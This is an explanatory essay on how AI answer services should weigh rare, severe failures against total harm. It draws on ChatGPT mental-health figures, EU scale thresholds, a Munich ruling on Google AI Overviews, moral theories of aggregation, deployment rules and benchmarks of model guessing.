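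OpenAI's post didn't convert the shares into numbers of people, but The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did, using about 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people for the first group and 560,000 for the second. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new shares. If the 0.15% share still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week, or 1.8 million with the 1.2 billion users OpenAI reported in November.

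The 1.2 million people are in distress, whether or not ChatGPT has failed them. OpenAI also reported that its newest model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give a sound estimate of how many people ChatGPT fails, because OpenAI chose those conversations for being likely to go wrong and warns that the results don't represent ordinary use.

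The 0.15% estimate is uncertain. OpenAI points out that when something is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more people who don't have it than people who do. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 1.1 million people and wrongly flag 8 million, so only about one flag in eight would be right. Small changes in the definition or the detector could therefore change the estimate a lot.

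By the argument at the start, the large count doesn't strengthen the case against ChatGPT. A chatbot with 8,000 users and the same mix of people would have 12 users in this situation each week, and each of them would matter as much as each of the 1.2 million.

### The cost of a fix

The number of users does matter when a company decides how much to spend on preventing failures, because most of the cost of that work stays the same however many people use the model. For example, more than 170 mental health clinicians helped OpenAI improve its model, and the company estimated that its updates had reduced the rate of replies falling short of its standards on self-harm and suicide by 65%.

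Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the people in this group get a seriously bad reply each week, and that a fix costing $10 million prevents 65% of those replies:

| | ChatGPT | Small chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 800 million | 8,000 |
| People in the group | 1.2 million | 12 |
| Bad replies prevented in a year | about 406,000 | about 4 |
| Cost of each one prevented | about $25 | about $2.5 million |

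In general, a fix that costs C and lowers the failure probability by d is worth making when N × d × h is greater than C. As N grows, more fixes pass this test, so a company should aim for a lower failure rate.

This is the most convincing reason to think the number of users matters. A company can choose how much to improve a service as well as whether to run it. A large company that leaves its failure rate at the level of a small one does the same harm per user, but it has much less of an excuse because it has passed up fixes that were well worth their cost.

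A kind of question that makes up one in a million queries comes up about once every three years on a service that handles a thousand queries a day, but a thousand times a day on a service that handles a billion. At that volume, it may well deserve an engineer's attention. A query that only one person will ever make still doesn't justify its own fix, but a general improvement, such as better detection of data voids, can cover millions of these queries at once.

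Testing is also mostly a fixed cost. By the rule of three, supporting a given claim about the failure rate requires the same number of answers without a failure, however many users a company has. Bader told Ortiz that companies deploying AI on this scale are obliged to pay for independent audits, and here the appeal to scale is sound. An audit that would bankrupt the maker of a small chatbot costs Google a tiny fraction of a cent per user.

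Small services can sometimes share these costs by renting a model from a large company that has already made the fixes. The argument implies only that small services will find it harder to improve alone, not that they must be worse.

### Forty-five million users

European law gives large services more duties than small ones. Under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, special rules apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. The threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more.

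The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT was the first chatbot to come under these rules, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, and had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, including assessing and reducing the systemic risks of its service, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

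If 159 separate chatbots had a million European users each, none of them would have these duties, although together they might do the same harm. *DSA Recital 76*, part of the law's explanatory introduction, justifies the difference on the grounds that services which reach a significant share of the population may have a "disproportionate impact". This suggests that harm grows faster than the audience, which can happen with effects on elections and public health, two of the systemic risks the law lists. The recital also calls for duties in proportion to a service's impact on society, which fits the argument about fixed costs.

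Neither argument justifies setting the threshold at exactly 45 million. Nothing important changes when a service gains the last few users it needs to reach the threshold, and a specialized service with a million users could be more dangerous than a general one with a hundred million. The lawmakers had some doubts themselves and asked for an early review of whether the threshold captures the services that create systemic risks (European Commission, 2025).

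The EU AI Act gives reach a smaller role. It has special rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can designate other models, and reach is one of the criteria. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end-users is another criterion, but the Act sets no threshold for it. A model can fall under these rules before anybody has used it, because the main test is the amount of computation used in training, which is a rough measure of what the model can do.

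### The Munich ruling

German courts can hold Google responsible for a single false answer without considering how many users Google has. In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making certain false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes a search for the name of a publisher's online shop plus the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. On two days in January, the Overview answered "yes" and listed signs of fraud, such as luring customers into subscriptions. It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The first source it cited, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publishers. This was almost the reverse of the Love case, because the false answer made an apparently honest business look fraudulent.

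Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and was liable only if it ignored an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the Overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. A third reason, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, was that victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy, because they couldn't sue websites that had never made the claims. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual.

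The court didn't consider how often Overviews are right or how many people had seen these two, and Google's arguments, as the judgment summarizes them, don't include an error rate. German law doesn't require fault for an order to stop making a false statement, so careful testing would have been no defense. The court weighed Google's interests against the publishers' reputation only in relation to the accusations themselves. It regarded Google's interest as mainly commercial and gave it little weight where the accusations had no basis in fact.

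The court came closest to weighing the overall benefits of the system when it discussed whether Overviews are necessary. Earlier German rulings had protected search engines partly because people couldn't use the internet without them. The court accepted that many users may find Overviews convenient, but said ordinary results already let them find what they need. Google argued that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that Overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

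By the time of the ruling, Google was showing different Overviews, including ones that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. That wasn't enough, because Google had made no binding promise and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would repeat the false claims.

Outside court, Google did argue from average accuracy. It said the "vast majority" of answers are accurate and announced an appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The publishers could have accepted that claim about accuracy without weakening their case. The court didn't need to decide whether it is fair to weigh other people's benefits against harm to a few.

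Liability of this type fits the argument that scale doesn't matter. A service with a thousand times as many false accusations faces up to a thousand times as many claims, and each claim counts the same. In practice the pressure on Google is weaker, because a falsely accused company has to discover the answer, prove that it appeared and pay a lawyer. The ruling also protects only the people and companies that an answer describes. Somebody who took the wrong dose of a medicine because of an Overview would need a different legal basis for a claim.

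## Does it matter that the harm falls on few people

The Munich court could protect two publishers without deciding whether a benefit to millions can outweigh harm to a few, a question philosophers have debated for decades. A hypothetical comparison of two systems, each with a billion users and the same benefits, isolates that question.

The spread system gives every user trivial wrong answers, such as the wrong closing time for a shop, and each user loses one hour a year to them. The concentrated system makes no trivial mistakes, but every year its wrong answers take 100,000 hours of good life, or about 11 years, from each of 10,000 users. Both systems do a billion hours of harm a year. In this example, these hours measure severity exactly, including grief, lost money and every other effect.

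Many people will still think the concentrated system is worse, perhaps partly because they doubt that the two systems do equal harm in total. An early death devastates a family, and one person who loses $50,000 usually suffers more than 50,000 people who lose a dollar each do combined. But the severity assigned to serious harm here already includes these effects. Anyone who still prefers the spread system needs a reason to count some hours of harm more than others.

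Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce, so to them the two systems are equally bad. They can explain the feeling that one is worse as a useful habit, since people often underestimate rare and serious harms, but better estimates would correct that.

### Priority to the worse off

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described prioritarianism, the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Prioritarians care about each person's absolute level of well-being and don't object to inequality as such. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

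The view doesn't say how much priority the worse off should get. One simple way to express it is to value a life with w good hours at √w, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before. A harm then counts as the fall in √w, added up over everyone who suffers it:

| | Good hours before the harm | Weighted harm | Compared with the spread system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread system | 600,000 | 645,000 | 1 |
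| Concentrated system, typical victims | 600,000 | 675,000 | 1.05 |
| Concentrated system, badly off victims | 200,000 | 1,310,000 | 2.03 |

The concentrated system is about 5% worse even if its victims start out as well off as everyone else, because a large loss leaves them badly off. If they start out badly off, its harm counts about double. With a logarithm, which gives more priority to the worse off than a square root does, the concentrated system would be 9% worse in the first case and about four times as bad in the second.

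So the size of the adjustment depends heavily on who the victims are. Parfit also noted that "worse off" can refer to a person's whole life or only to the present. A prosperous retired person with a rare cancer may be badly off now but have had a better life than most users. No study described so far measures how well off people who ask void queries are in either sense.

### Comparing complaints one at a time

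Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), rules out adding up harms across people. It holds that an action is wrong if nobody could justify it by principles that no one could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that only individuals' own reasons for rejecting a principle count, so people can't combine small complaints to outweigh a large one.

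Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a man named Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him now, however many people are watching. Bertram doubts that most people would agree.

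On this view the spread system is clearly better, because the strongest complaint against it is the loss of one hour, compared with 100,000 hours for the concentrated system. Adding another hundred billion users who each lose an hour wouldn't change the result, so an analyst couldn't express the extra weight given to concentrated harm as a fixed multiple.

The small number of victims seems to matter because, when the total harm is fixed, harming fewer people means harming each of them more. The number itself doesn't strengthen anyone's complaint. If a system that concentrates harm on 10,000 people harmed 10 million just as badly, each of them would have the same complaint.

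The encyclopedia describes an awkward case that Parfit devised. Without help, a person called Blue and a million others will all live to 30. One policy would let Blue live to 70 and do nothing for the others. Another would let everybody live to 35. Blue would live 35 years longer under the first policy than under the second, while each of the others would live only five years longer under the second. Comparing complaints one at a time therefore favors Blue, which Parfit thought was clearly wrong.

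Contractualists can treat nearly equal complaints as equal and use the number of people on each side to break the tie, but 35 years and five years aren't nearly equal. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that he never imagined his book had solved the problem.

A company could face a similar choice. Suppose one fix would save a single user 100,000 hours, and another at the same cost would save each of a million users 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. Strict contractualism favors the fix for the single user, which is hard to accept. A more plausible version would let serious losses add up and ignore only trivial ones. It would still prefer the spread system to the concentrated one, but someone would have to decide how small a loss must be to be ignored.

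### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argues that the number of people harmed doesn't matter in itself. He imagines having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers, he would flip a coin. He would do the same in a choice between one person and fifty.

When someone says that five deaths are worse than one, Taurek asks for whom they are worse, since nobody loses more than one life. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

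If Taurek is right, the two systems aren't equally bad, because no one person suffers all of the spread system's billion hours. But it doesn't follow that the concentrated system is worse. Taurek explicitly declines to argue that one person's greater pain must take priority over many people's smaller pains. He even thinks someone with no special obligations may save one person's arm instead of another person's life. He argues that the arm's owner could permissibly make that choice, and that a bystander may take the owner's side.

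Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questions whether the bystander may do whatever the owner may do. One difference is that the bystander doesn't stand to lose an arm. Extending the owner's permission to a company is even less convincing. Taurek sets aside special obligations, such as a doctor's to regular patients, but a company arguably has some obligations to all its users.

His view also has a strange result for safety work. If engineers could fix only one of two dangerous answers, and one would kill fifty people while the other would kill one, they could toss a coin. Contractualists can reply without adding up losses. One of the fifty could object that the engineers would also toss a coin if each answer would kill one person, so tossing one here gives no weight to the danger the objector faces.

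### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after they know who has suffered. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues for comparing them beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes the main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines:

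| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one paralyzed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death |
| 3 | 999,000 children have full health, and 1,000 whom doctors can already name die |

Vaccines 2 and 3 each lead to about 1,000 deaths, so someone who compares outcomes prefers vaccine 1 to both. Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralyzed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 2 then has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, so a person who cared about only one child would choose it, whichever child that was. If a child dies, the doctors can truthfully tell the parents that they chose what was best for that child, given what they knew.

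By this reasoning, the two AI systems are equally good if the serious failures affect users at random. Each user of the concentrated system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 100,000 hours. That is an expected loss of one hour, the same as in the spread system. If each user gains more than an hour from the correct answers, both systems improve each user's prospects, and this form of contractualism permits both.

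The argument is a weaker justification to the 10,000 people who end up worse off. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging by prospects can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, go further and reject the appeal to prospects in some cases. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first would leave both with a considerable impairment (a utility of 0.8). The second would leave one child with perfect sight (1) and the other severely impaired (0.65), but nobody knows which child would be which. Each child's expected utility with the second medicine is 0.825, so both have better prospects with it.

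But suppose Teresa cares enough about the worse-off child that she would choose the first medicine if she knew Bill would lose out, and also if she knew Adam would. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should choose it now, because she already knows she would choose it with full information.

Similarly, a prioritarian who knew the names of the concentrated system's victims would prefer the spread system, whoever the victims were, and so should prefer it without knowing their names. This holds even if the concentrated system gives everybody slightly better prospects. With the square-root weighting, the number of victims in the concentrated system would have to fall from 10,000 to about 9,560 before that system became the better choice. A prioritarian who applied the weighting to prospects would switch to the concentrated system as soon as the number fell below 10,000.

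The argument applies only when full information would always favor the same option. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that someone acting as a person's agent may have good reason to follow that person's expected interests. As a real-world example, they use an American health task force's 2009 decision not to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. The expected drawbacks of screening slightly outweighed the benefits for each woman, but without it some would die early. They think public officials should also care about those who end up worst off. A company could say that it is only its users' agent, though that is less convincing for a service billions of people rely on.

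*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that judging purely by outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while judging purely by prospects may turn contractualism into ordinary cost–benefit analysis. Driving, for example, is certain to kill some blameless pedestrians, so considering only their complaints afterwards would rule it out, along with almost any answering service with a billion users. According to Rüger, Scanlon has since given up judging by outcomes and credits Frick's work for the change. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people live under.

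### Users with worse prospects

The defense based on prospects is strongest when everyone faces the same risk. Suppose instead that 1% of users, or 10 million people, suffer 80% of the concentrated system's serious failures, perhaps because they speak a language with few reliable web pages. Suppose also that correct answers save each user five hours a year:

| | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net |
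|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk users (1%) | 5 hours | 80 hours | −75 hours |
| Everyone else (99%) | 5 hours | 0.2 hours | +4.8 hours |

When the same total harm is concentrated on a few high-risk users, the company can no longer tell every user that the system's expected benefits to them outweighed its expected harms, because for the high-risk users the expected harms were greater from the start.

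Frick would give such people priority up to a point. In one of his examples, rescuers can spend money either to save a trapped miner or to cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future miners. Cutting the risk would save two lives on average, but Frick would save the trapped miner, whose individual claim is stronger. He accepts that the total loss of life should decide if enough future miners would be expected to die. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) discusses the same conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk, and concludes that judging by each person's prospects may not fit all our intuitions about it.

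One reply is that high-risk users may gain more from the system's other answers. Somebody with a rare illness may ask it hundreds of questions and get mostly good answers. If those answers saved them 100 hours a year instead of five, they would expect a net gain of 20 hours, and the system would again improve everyone's prospects.

That reply works as an argument against shutting down the whole system. It is weaker if the company could prevent the dangerous answers and keep the good ones, because the users could then have the full 100 hours. Their complaint is about the dangerous answers, and the benefits of the good answers justify those only if the company can't provide the good answers without the dangerous ones.

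The encyclopedia discusses a harder case, in which debris from a plane kills Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel. Contractualists can reply that Jeb gains from a broader principle that lets people pursue their own ways of life even when this puts others at slight risk. They could give the same reply to someone who never uses AI. But the principle covers only small risks, so it can't justify exposing one group to a large risk that a company could cheaply reduce.

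Companies might also say that they don't know who the high-risk users are. Frick allows a similar excuse when identifying the victims would be too expensive. Rüger thinks ignorance shouldn't matter so much and imagines 26 hostages in glass boxes to test the idea. A villain will either kill the one hostage behind ordinary glass or fire at the other 25, whose thicker glass will save their lives but leave them slightly disfigured. If the boxes are transparent, contractualists would save the one. If the boxes are opaque, no one knows who is behind the ordinary glass, and each hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at it, so judging by prospects favors letting that person die. Rüger finds it absurd that the choice could depend on whether the boxes are transparent.

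Even on Frick's view, a company with detailed logs has a poor excuse for not knowing which groups get the most bad answers, because it could study this at a modest cost. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if Teresa could easily have found out which child would lose but didn't, she couldn't justify her choice to that child by pleading ignorance.

### People who went looking for it

Some people who get false answers were looking for them. A person who searches for more conspiracy theory content seems to have a weaker complaint than a patient who asks about an unusual drug.

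In the encyclopedia's example, a city has to remove hazardous waste. Officials put up barriers and warn everybody to stay indoors, but one woman, called Curious, climbs over to look and damages her lungs. On one account, she gave up her claim to protection by ignoring the warnings. Scanlon puts more weight on whether people had a good enough opportunity to avoid the harm. Someone who absentmindedly forgets to collect theater tickets is responsible for missing the play, even though they didn't decide to miss it.

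Both accounts require officials to do their part first, and AI companies often haven't done theirs. In the planted-page experiment by Guerra and colleagues, most answers that used the invented material expressed no doubt about it, so they gave users no warning to ignore.

The strength of the objection also depends on why someone made the search:

- A person who wants false material, sees a clear warning and carries on has a weaker complaint.
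- Someone who types a phrase from a broadcast or a social media post chose to search, but may not know that manipulators have filled the results. The manipulators deserve much of the blame, but the company still has a duty to guard against a trick it can foresee.
- Someone who copies a headline to check a story is trying to be careful. Not knowing how to word a search isn't a decision to accept the risk.

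A company usually can't tell people who want false material from people who don't, because both may type the same words. Suppose 60% of the people who search for a phrase want false material, and a company halves the weight of their complaints but not of anyone else's. If everyone suffers equally, the total weight falls by only 30%. People who already believe the false material may also be less affected by a bad answer, but that lowers the severity of the harm and isn't a further reason to discount their complaints.

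Some harms may also be unjustifiable even when the victims' own choices led to them. An essay in Boston Review argues that whether people could have avoided a bad outcome doesn't necessarily settle what society owes them. Society could still guarantee everyone essential medical treatment, for example. By the same reasoning, a company could owe everyone protection from dangerous medical advice, including people who asked a foolish question.

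The responsibility objection doesn't apply to third parties. A parent who looks for evidence that a useless remedy works may give it to a child who made no choice. Dylann Roof wrote that a Google search had changed him, but the nine people he murdered had no part in it. The asker's responsibility and benefits don't weaken the complaint of such victims, who may gain nothing from the search.

### When concentrated harm counts for more

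None of these views gives a failure extra weight just because few people ask the question. The extra weight comes from how much each person loses, how well off they are or how much risk they face:

| View | When harm to a few counts for more than its expected total |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Never |
| Prioritarian, judging outcomes | When individual losses are large, and especially when the victims were already badly off |
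| Prioritarian, judging prospects | When the people at risk have poor prospects |
| Contractualist, judging outcomes | When each victim loses far more than anyone would under the alternative |
| Contractualist, judging prospects | When some people face much greater risks than others, and the company knows or could cheaply find out who they are |
| Taurek | No general rule |

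## Deployment rules that count the tail, and the choice not to answer

A company that has decided how much weight rare, serious failures deserve still needs a rule for choosing between systems. In the example of a billion answers a day, ordinary queries fail 0.5% of the time with a severity of 1, and the 0.1% that are void queries fail 30% of the time with a severity of 100. Suppose engineers can keep this system or replace it with one of three others:

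- A polished system makes fewer common mistakes and fails on 0.4% of ordinary queries, but does no better on void queries.
- A balanced system fails on 15% of void queries and is otherwise unchanged.
- A specialist system fails on only 5% of void queries, but on 3% of ordinary ones.

### Four rules, three choices

As before, p(q) is a query's share of searches, f(q) its failure probability and s(q) its severity. The first rule minimizes the average error, Σ p(q) × f(q), and the second minimizes the expected harm, Σ p(q) × f(q) × s(q). The third minimizes a different average:

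conditional value at risk = (1/α) × Σ p(q) × f(q) × s(q), summed over only the worst share α of queries

The fourth sets a ceiling c on the failure rate in every identified group g:

Σ p(q) × f(q) ÷ Σ p(q) ≤ c, with both sums over the queries in g

Conditional value at risk comes from finance, where it is the average loss in the worst x% of cases. To calculate it here, an analyst ranks queries by expected harm, f(q) × s(q), and averages that harm over the top 0.1% of traffic. Those are the void queries, and their average is 0.3 × 100 = 30, compared with 0.035 for all queries. Ranking answers by the harm they actually did gives almost the same average, 30.7, for the worst million answers in a day, which are the 300,000 void failures and 700,000 of the ordinary failures.

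| System | Average error | Expected harm | Average harm in worst 0.1% | Failure rate on void queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.53% | 0.035 | 30 | 30% |
| Polished | 0.43% | 0.034 | 30 | 30% |
| Balanced | 0.51% | 0.020 | 15 | 15% |
| Specialist | 3.00% | 0.035 | 5 | 5% |

A company picks the polished system if it minimizes average error, the balanced system if it minimizes expected harm, and the specialist if it minimizes conditional value at risk. If it instead caps the error rate at 10% for both ordinary and void queries, only the specialist qualifies, but at 20% the balanced system does too.

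The current system and the specialist each cause almost exactly the same total harm, about 35 million units a day. Someone who thinks rare failures should count only for their expected harm has almost no reason to prefer one over the other. Choosing the specialist over the balanced system means accepting 75% more total harm to make the worst queries safer. Only the second claim, together with one of the moral grounds for it, could justify that choice.

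### How each rule goes wrong

Average error leads the company to the polished system, which reduces harm by only 3%.

Expected harm depends on how severe each failure is, and there is no agreed way to compare wrong museum dates with a missed diagnosis. But a rough estimate is often enough to choose a system. The balanced system does less harm than both the polished one and the specialist if a void failure is between about 7 and 250 times as bad as an ordinary failure, so people who put the ratio at 20 or at 200 would make the same choice. Below that range the polished system does the least harm of the three, and above it the specialist does.

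Conditional value at risk also uses severities, but its estimate relies on much less data. The worst 0.1% of a random sample of 10,000 is ten queries, too few to tell an average harm of 10 from one of 60. The choice of α matters too, because the same system scores 30 for the worst 0.1% of queries, 3 for the worst 1% and 0.3 for the worst 10%. The measure ignores harm outside the chosen share, so the specialist's score doesn't reflect the roughly 25 million more ordinary mistakes it makes each day than the current system.

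The measure can also miss harm concentrated on a few people, because it ranks queries. In the earlier case where 1% of a billion users ask 80% of the void queries, each of those users can expect about 878 units of harm a year, compared with about 13 if everyone asked void queries equally often. The average for the worst 0.1% of queries is 30 in both cases. The moral arguments for giving concentrated harm extra weight are about how much each person loses or risks, so a company that accepts them should rank users instead, which requires following the same people over time.

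Group ceilings don't require anyone to assign severities, but they work only if the groups are the right ones. Suppose a company sets a 1% ceiling on failures in each subject area, and its 50 million health queries a day include 100,000 void queries. If the void queries fail 30% of the time and the rest fail 0.5% of the time, the health group passes with a failure rate of 0.56%. Narrower groups would catch the problem but need more testing. By the rule of three, supporting a 1% ceiling takes at least 300 checked answers per group. A thousand groups would need 300,000 answers, or 25,000 hours of work at five minutes each.

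Groups can also consist of people. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested Google Search with accounts for users aged 11 and 15. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the testers ran more than 2,600 searches and rated the AI features an "unacceptable risk" for children. One answer to a question about a mental health crisis gave an outdated hotline. Google replied that many of the prompts were "ambiguous and contrived" and didn't reflect how people typically use Search. This is a fair objection to using the test to estimate the overall error rate. It is a weaker defense against a group ceiling, which depends on how children in a crisis word their questions, even if that wording is untypical.

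### Training for the worst group

Researchers have also built the fourth rule into training. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a feedback loop in which a system serves a minority group badly, some of its members leave, and the next version learns from even less of their data. They minimized the highest average error that any group above a certain size could have, so nobody had to identify the groups first. Conditional value at risk is similar, because the average error over the worst 0.1% of queries is the highest that any group of that size could have.

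Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) used labeled groups in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. A network can do well on average by using the background, but then fail on a landbird beside a lake. Training for the worst group did little by itself, because large networks could already fit every training example in every group. It worked when the researchers also limited how closely the networks fitted the data.

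Later work has tried to reduce the need for group labels. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. It still needs group labels on a small set of examples for tuning. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses worst-group training on a small language model to decide how much of each kind of text a larger one should learn from, partly to improve the larger model's average performance.

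These methods can help when the training data contains the right answers but the model hasn't learned them well. They can't supply a reliable page that nobody has written. For a data void like this, the most useful thing a model could learn is to recognize it and decline to answer.

### When to withhold an answer

None of the four rules counts benefits, so a system that never answered anything would get a perfect score on all of them. To decide when declining to answer is worthwhile, a company has to count what people lose when they don't get an answer.

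Take a single query with failure probability f and severity s, and let b be the benefit of a correct answer compared with no answer. Answering is worth (1 − f) × b − f × s on average, and withholding is worth nothing. The company should therefore withhold the answer when

f × s > (1 − f) × b

For void queries in the example, f is 0.3 and s is 100, so withholding is better when 30 is greater than 0.7 × b, or when b is below about 43. At that threshold, a correct answer does about 43% as much good as a wrong answer does harm.

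The condition can also be written as f > b/(b + s). If a correct answer is worth 0.1, as assumed earlier, the company should withhold answers to void queries that fail more than 0.1% of the time. The limit for ordinary queries, which have a severity of 1, is about 9%. They fail only 0.5% of the time, so the company should keep answering them.

Deployment is then a separate choice for each query, and Google already makes such choices. In its May 2024 post, Google wrote that it aims not to show AI Overviews on hard news topics, where answers need to be fresh and factual. If its systems recognize the topic in time, that policy covers breaking-news voids, which were the easiest kind to exploit in the planted-page experiment by Guerra and colleagues.

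Void queries are harder to recognize in general. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 1% of ordinary queries. It then withholds about 10.8 million answers a day, of which only 800,000, or 7%, are answers to void queries. With b at 0.1, this is still well worthwhile, because it prevents 24 million units of harm and gives up about one million units of benefit. But if each correct answer is worth more than about 2.3 units, the system loses more than it gains. That limit was 43 when the company could identify void queries perfectly, so even a 1% false-alarm rate lowers it greatly.

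### What people get instead

So far withholding has been worth nothing, as if the person simply gave up. Most people will look at the ordinary results instead. If these lead them to a correct answer with probability u and to a wrong one with probability w, the condition becomes

(f − w) × s > (1 − f − u) × b

For the same void query, with f at 0.3 and s at 100, the limit depends heavily on the ordinary results:

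| Right answer from ordinary results | Wrong answer | No answer | Withhold if b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 43 |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 25 |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 125 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | Never withhold |

In the last row, the ordinary results mislead people as often as the AI answer does and help them less often, so removing the answer makes things worse. This could easily happen in a data void. Robertson and colleagues found that for queries that had received Google's low-quality banner in both earlier rounds, the websites still averaged a quality score of only 0.62 after the banners disappeared, compared with 0.79 for all queries.

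A fluent summary of low-quality sites may mislead people more often than the sites themselves do. A company could measure the difference by withholding AI answers to void queries from a random half of users, then asking both halves what they concluded. None of the studies described so far did this.

People with few alternatives may lose the most from withholding answers. A patient with a rare disease may have a doctor who has never seen a case, and a speaker of a small language may not be able to read the English pages. Suppose 200,000 of the million void queries a day come from people like these, for whom a correct answer is worth 60 units, and the other 800,000 come from people for whom it is worth 5. Every query still has a 30% chance of a failure with a severity of 100.

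Withholding every void answer prevents 30 million units of harm and loses 11.2 million units of benefit, so the total improves by 18.8 million. But the people with few alternatives end up 2.4 million units worse off, because each answer gave them an average of 42 units of benefit and 30 of harm. Withholding answers from only the other 800,000 would improve the total by 21.2 million. Blanket abstention can therefore repeat the original mistake of relying on a good total that hides a loss to a minority.

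A ceiling on failures in each group makes this worse if a company can meet it by declining to answer. A service that stopped answering medical questions in Welsh would have no failures on them. A company that sets such ceilings should therefore also set a minimum share of queries to answer in each group. In some cases it could fill the void instead, for example by having the model read English medical pages and answer in the person's own language.

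### How often leading models guess

A system that withholds answers needs some estimate of when it is likely to be wrong. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of this in *AA-Omniscience*. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software, and have short, exact answers that only an expert would be likely to know. The researchers tell each model to answer only if it is confident, and they tell it that no answer is better than a wrong one.

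They call their main measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate leaves out questions the model answers correctly, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The latest version of the test has 3,000 questions. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

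The rate is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 has a high rate partly because it leaves few questions without a correct answer. Its overall score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 48. Together with a rate of 50%, that means it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. The last two columns give each model a point for a correct answer and take off one point or ten for a wrong one:

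| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | −108 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | 27 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the most accurate model, but Gemini 4 Carbon is best if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and Gemini 4 Argon is best if the harm is ten times the good. The best model for trivia may therefore not be the best for drug doses, where a wrong answer can do more harm.

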